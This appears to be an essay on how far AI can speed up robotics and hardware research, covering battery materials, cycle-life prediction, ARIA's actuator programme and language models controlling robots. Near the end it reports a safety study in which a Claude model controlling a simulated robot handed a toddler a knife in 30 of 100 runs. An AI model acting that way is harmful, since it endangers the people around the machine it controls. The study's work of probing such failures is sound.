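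Battery researchers can list far more materials than they can test. In 2025, Chibueze Amanchukwu's group at the University of Chicago published a way to narrow the search with AI. Their model used test results for 58 electrolytes to pick promising ones from a million candidates. The group built cells with about ten of them, gave the results to the model and repeated the process. After roughly 70 tests, they had four new electrolytes that matched the best known for their type of cell.

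Proposing a material is much easier than making it. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models searched for insulators that could carry heat out of computer chips. The best model found four new materials per run by calculation, but only one proposal from all seven models had a plausible route to making it. The company is now trying to make the proposed materials in its laboratory. A stability check that MIT researchers have added to such models should reduce unusable proposals, according to Winn (2026), in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*.

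AI can also run physical experiments. Import AI (2026) describes stations where coding agents write control software, test it on a pair of real robot arms, judge the result and reset the scene for the next attempt. Their software succeeded at a simple task 99% of the time. The method suits only tasks that a machine can check and reset by itself, so it would work better for stacking blocks than for tests that destroy the part.

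| What AI did | Gain | Did anyone build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaped a jumping robot (MIT) | jumped 41% higher | yes |
| Chose battery electrolytes (Chicago) | four matched the best known | yes, in small cells |
| Proposed chip materials (Discovered Materials) | up to four per run, by calculation | attempts under way |
| Modelled a car transmission (Williams) | not measured | only a computer model |

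None of these is a robot's motor, and it is hard to find an AI-designed motor that anyone has built and measured.

### Why experiments could set the pace

Inference Magazine argues that hardware research will not speed up as much as AI research, because researchers can test a new AI system entirely on a computer but have to build a new robot part to find out how it behaves. An AI could suggest where to place the sensors in an artificial skin, for example, but simulating the skin is a poor substitute for a month of intense use. The magazine expects AI to reduce the number of design rounds until prototyping and manufacturing limit the speed of progress. How much AI can speed up hardware research depends mainly on how accurate simulations can become.

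A simple formula shows what a fixed delay does. Suppose a share s of a development cycle cannot be shortened, and AI makes the rest k times faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

However large k becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/s. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share that can't be shortened | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
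| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Suppose a company spends six weeks designing a robot hand, three weeks making it and four weeks running it until something breaks. If only the test time is fixed, the fixed share of the cycle, s, is 4/13 and the cycle can speed up at most 3.25 times. If the time to make the hand is also fixed, the limit is 1.9 times.

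The bound applies to one round of development. An AI that understood the problem better might need four rounds instead of eight, which would double the total speed-up. A company could also test 20 robot hands at once in the same four weeks. Better simulation would probably help most by avoiding rounds.

If batteries improved four times as fast as they have since 1991, a robot's running time would double in about three and a half years instead of 14, although the chemical limits on how much energy batteries can store would not change.

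### A battery from laboratory to factory

John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported the cathode for the first lithium-ion cells in 1980. Akira Yoshino built a prototype cell in 1985, and Sony began selling cells in 1991. QuantumScape's solid-state cell has already been in development for longer than those 11 years.

| Step | QuantumScape's dates | Has AI shortened this step by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
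| Find materials and make a working cell | 2010 to 2020 | yes for the search, less for making samples |
| Send multilayer prototypes to carmakers | December 2022 | little sign of it |
| Test how many charges the cell survives | result in January 2024 | yes, in trials |
| Make the first commercial design in small numbers | from October 2024 | little sign of it |
| Mass production | still ahead in September 2026 | little sign of it |

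In January 2024, Volkswagen's battery company, PowerCo, found that a QuantumScape prototype kept 95% of its capacity after more than 1,000 charges in a test lasting several months. More than two and a half years later, Pasternack (2026), in *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades*, still saw the central question as whether QuantumScape and its American rival Factorial could mass-produce their cells.

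About six of QuantumScape's 16 years came after it had a working cell. If AI had eliminated the first ten years but not shortened the last six, the whole process would have been only 2.7 times faster. This estimate is too pessimistic about the last six years, since much of that work was engineering that AI could have sped up, but too optimistic about the first ten, which also included a lot of laboratory work.

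AI has shortened cycle-life testing more clearly than the other late steps. A cell that takes two hours to charge and two to discharge completes six cycles a day, so 1,000 cycles take 167 days. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid most of that wait. The team worked with the battery maker Farasis to test it on 123 large cells of eight types, some with silicon in the anode or a very high-nickel cathode.

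Researchers trained software on public records of small cylindrical cells that others had already worn out. The software then predicted how long new cells would last. For about half of them, it used data from the first 50 cycles. For the rest, it used only the planned temperature and charging and discharging rates, so nobody would have needed to build those cells. The predictions were off by 7.2% on average.

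Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would cut the time to evaluate all 123 cells from 1,333 days to 33, a factor of 40, but no one has run the 33-day programme. Predictions were less precise for groups of cells without test data, with a typical error of 142 cycles compared with 56 for the other groups. That may still be precise enough to discard weak designs early.

Researchers were predicting battery life from early test cycles before today's AI models existed. In 2020, Peter Attia and colleagues at Stanford used this method to compare 224 ways of fast-charging a cell in 16 days instead of more than 500. Battery energy has still improved at about the same rate since then, which suggests that testing was not the only constraint.

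### Failures that only time reveals

Engineers have several ways to speed up a test without AI, such as removing the idle time between charges. An electric car charged twice a week takes almost ten years to reach 1,000 charges, while a test rig does it in under six months.

Testing without pauses saves little time for a robot that rarely rests. A test rig that repeated Digit 5's cycle of running and charging nonstop would complete two years' worth of service in 22 months, only about 9% sooner than a robot on Agility's planned 20-hour day.

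Heat can also speed up aging tests. Many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C rise, so a battery at 45°C may age four times as fast as one at 25°C. But some damage is worse in the cold, such as metallic lithium building up on the anode during charging, and a hot test would miss it. Overloading a gear speeds up testing by wearing out the bearings much sooner, but it may also crack a tooth that wouldn't crack in normal use.

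Some failures give little early warning. Most of the cells that Zhang and colleagues tested lost capacity steadily at first and then much faster. For example, a cell that loses 1% of its original capacity every 100 cycles seems likely to fall to 80% after 2,000 cycles. If the loss speeds up to 1% every 25 cycles after cycle 800, the cell reaches 80% after only 1,100 cycles.

Software can learn to expect such a change only if earlier cells have shown it. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that software can apply what it learns to different cells, because they trained theirs on small cells whose capacity loss mostly didn't speed up in this way. But all their cells were lithium-ion, and a new chemistry might fail in a new way. They also counted a cell as worn out at 90% of its original capacity, while the usual threshold is 80% according to *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025),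 so their predictions stop before some of the steepest decline.

Mechanical parts can fail slowly too, as plastic tendons stretch, grease dries out and small cracks grow in metal. Running a thousand copies for a week doesn't reveal these failures, because each copy has aged only a week.

Testing also takes longer as a product improves. If a robot hand wears out in six weeks, its maker can find the weakest part in six weeks. Once the maker has fixed that part and the hand lasts a year, finding the next weakness takes a year. A company could avoid the wait by selling hands before it knew how long they lasted and replacing the ones that broke. That is reasonable when replacements are cheap and a broken hand hurts nobody, but not when a robot is lifting a patient.

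### Artificial muscles, magnetic gears and shared motors

ARIA's Robot Dexterity programme is a useful test of how quickly new actuators can arrive. It began in 2024, and in early 2025 ARIA announced £52 million for its projects, according to the University of Bristol. The whole programme now has £94 million, according to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*, and ARIA lists 26 funded teams.

Most progress so far has come from Artimus Robotics, an American company that makes soft artificial muscles called HASEL actuators. Each muscle contains a pouch of liquid with an electrode on either side. A voltage pulls the electrodes together, which squeezes the liquid into the rest of the pouch and changes its shape. Holding a position takes almost no energy because hardly any current flows, whereas the electric knee in the earlier example wasted 123 watts holding still.

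Artimus told ARIA that its muscles produced ten times as much force for their weight as when the project started, and that it had built a first hand with them. In a release on RoboticsTomorrow, it says its newest muscles have more than twice the mechanical output of the previous generation. Artimus gives no absolute values, so neither figure shows how the muscles compare with an electric motor. Besides force, a finger needs speed and a long service life. HASEL muscles also typically need thousands of volts.

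AI could help with some of the remaining problems. Artimus has mostly used materials designed for capacitors and expects much better performance from materials designed for artificial muscles, which automated search is well suited to finding. But Artimus is also working with an ARIA partner on time-consuming manufacturing steps, which a better material wouldn't necessarily remove.

Gudipat and Read (2025), in *Robot Actuators*, describe the other main approaches.

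| Approach | How it works | Public result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stretchy fibres and films (Elysium, Pliantics) | voltage squeezes a rubbery material, which changes length | no measured gain |
| Tiny surface-tension motors (Sangtera) | aim to fit inside a finger joint without a gear | the maker says hundreds of times the torque density of ordinary motors |
| Magnetic transmission (Wavedrives) | magnets pass on the force without touching | no measured gain |
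| Clutches that share a few motors (UPWARD) | voltage makes thin surfaces grip, connecting a joint to a moving drive | no measured gain |
| Air muscles (Stellar) | braided sleeves that air pressure contracts | project closed |

ARIA's update covers only three teams, so the others may have results that they haven't published.

Clutches could make robot hands much lighter. A hand with a 60-gram motor for each of its 20 joints carries 1.2 kilograms of motors. Three shared motors and 20 clutches of 10 grams each would weigh 380 grams, but the joints would have to share the power, so they couldn't all pull hard at once. Amish, Auletta and colleagues (2025) point out that existing clutches are bulky or too weak. Shadow Robot Company (2025) leads the UPWARD project, one of two projects on hands funded by £11 million from ARIA.

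Several ARIA teams are using AI to design hands, including one at Cambridge that develops hardware and control software together. The University of Cambridge's *Three Cambridge robotics projects part of £57m ARIA programme* announces that work but gives no results. Another team, Arthur Robotics, said in January 2026 that it had completed its first prototype hand (ARIA, *Robot hands with human capabilities*).

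After about two years, ARIA has several prototypes and a large improvement in one component. It is now spending more on turning components into complete systems that work outside the laboratory, and is accepting applications until 16 December 2026 from organisations to run a hub for this work. This fits Inference Magazine's argument that building and manufacturing are the slow steps. But it is weak evidence about the future, because most of the work predates the strongest AI models of late 2026.

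### Could AI simply steer today's robots?

A commenter replied to Inference Magazine that AI wouldn't need to wait for this research if it could steer existing robots at least as well as a remote operator does. The commenter, who admitted to not being an expert, suspected that teleoperated robots are more capable, cheaper and easier to mass-produce than most people assume, and remembered an old video of one folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house.

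*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a June 2026 experiment by Anthropic that showed AI was still far from removing the hardware limits. Claude Opus 4.7 had to connect to a four-legged robot and program it to find a beach ball, among other jobs. On the four tasks that every human team had finished, it took under 10 minutes, compared with about three hours for the faster team. But it couldn't get the robot to bring the ball back in a controlled way. People with a handheld controller could, so the robot's body was good enough for the task.

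*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the language models tested in July could make a simulated humanoid stand up. Balancing in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could send only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would need a fast, specialised controller to handle the joints.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures robot-control systems by their odds of beating an older model called π0. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. However, Playground reports that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

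In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) explains why more capable AI could matter more than a better robot. A language model running in a data centre can control many kinds of machine, so any robot with an internet connection could improve without new parts. He adds that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than ones with dedicated software, and that slow reasoning by the model and slow connections limit them.

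Language models also make mistakes about their surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues had Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to bring out failures. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models almost always behaved well when given the same situations as text.

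ARIA objects to the reasoning behind the commenter's reply. Its programme thesis says that a person successfully controlling a robot doesn't prove that the hardware is suitable, because the human brain is very good at working around bad hardware. A robot with better hands might need a much simpler and cheaper controller. This objection is fair for today's costs but weaker for the forecasting question, which assumes an AI as adaptable as a person.

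Good control could also make hardware last longer. Bearing life depends so steeply on load that cutting the load on a joint by a fifth would nearly double the life of its bearings. Fingertips would still wear from rubbing against the objects they handle.

Another commenter expects something between the two views. Existing robots would be too few and too limited at first, so people would have to build factories and run experiments for the AI. Better robots would gradually take over that work and speed it up, until people were no longer needed. Others replied that AI might find an unexpected shortcut to powerful robots.

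The case for steering existing robots is strongest for types that are already numerous, such as factory arms, and much weaker for humanoids.
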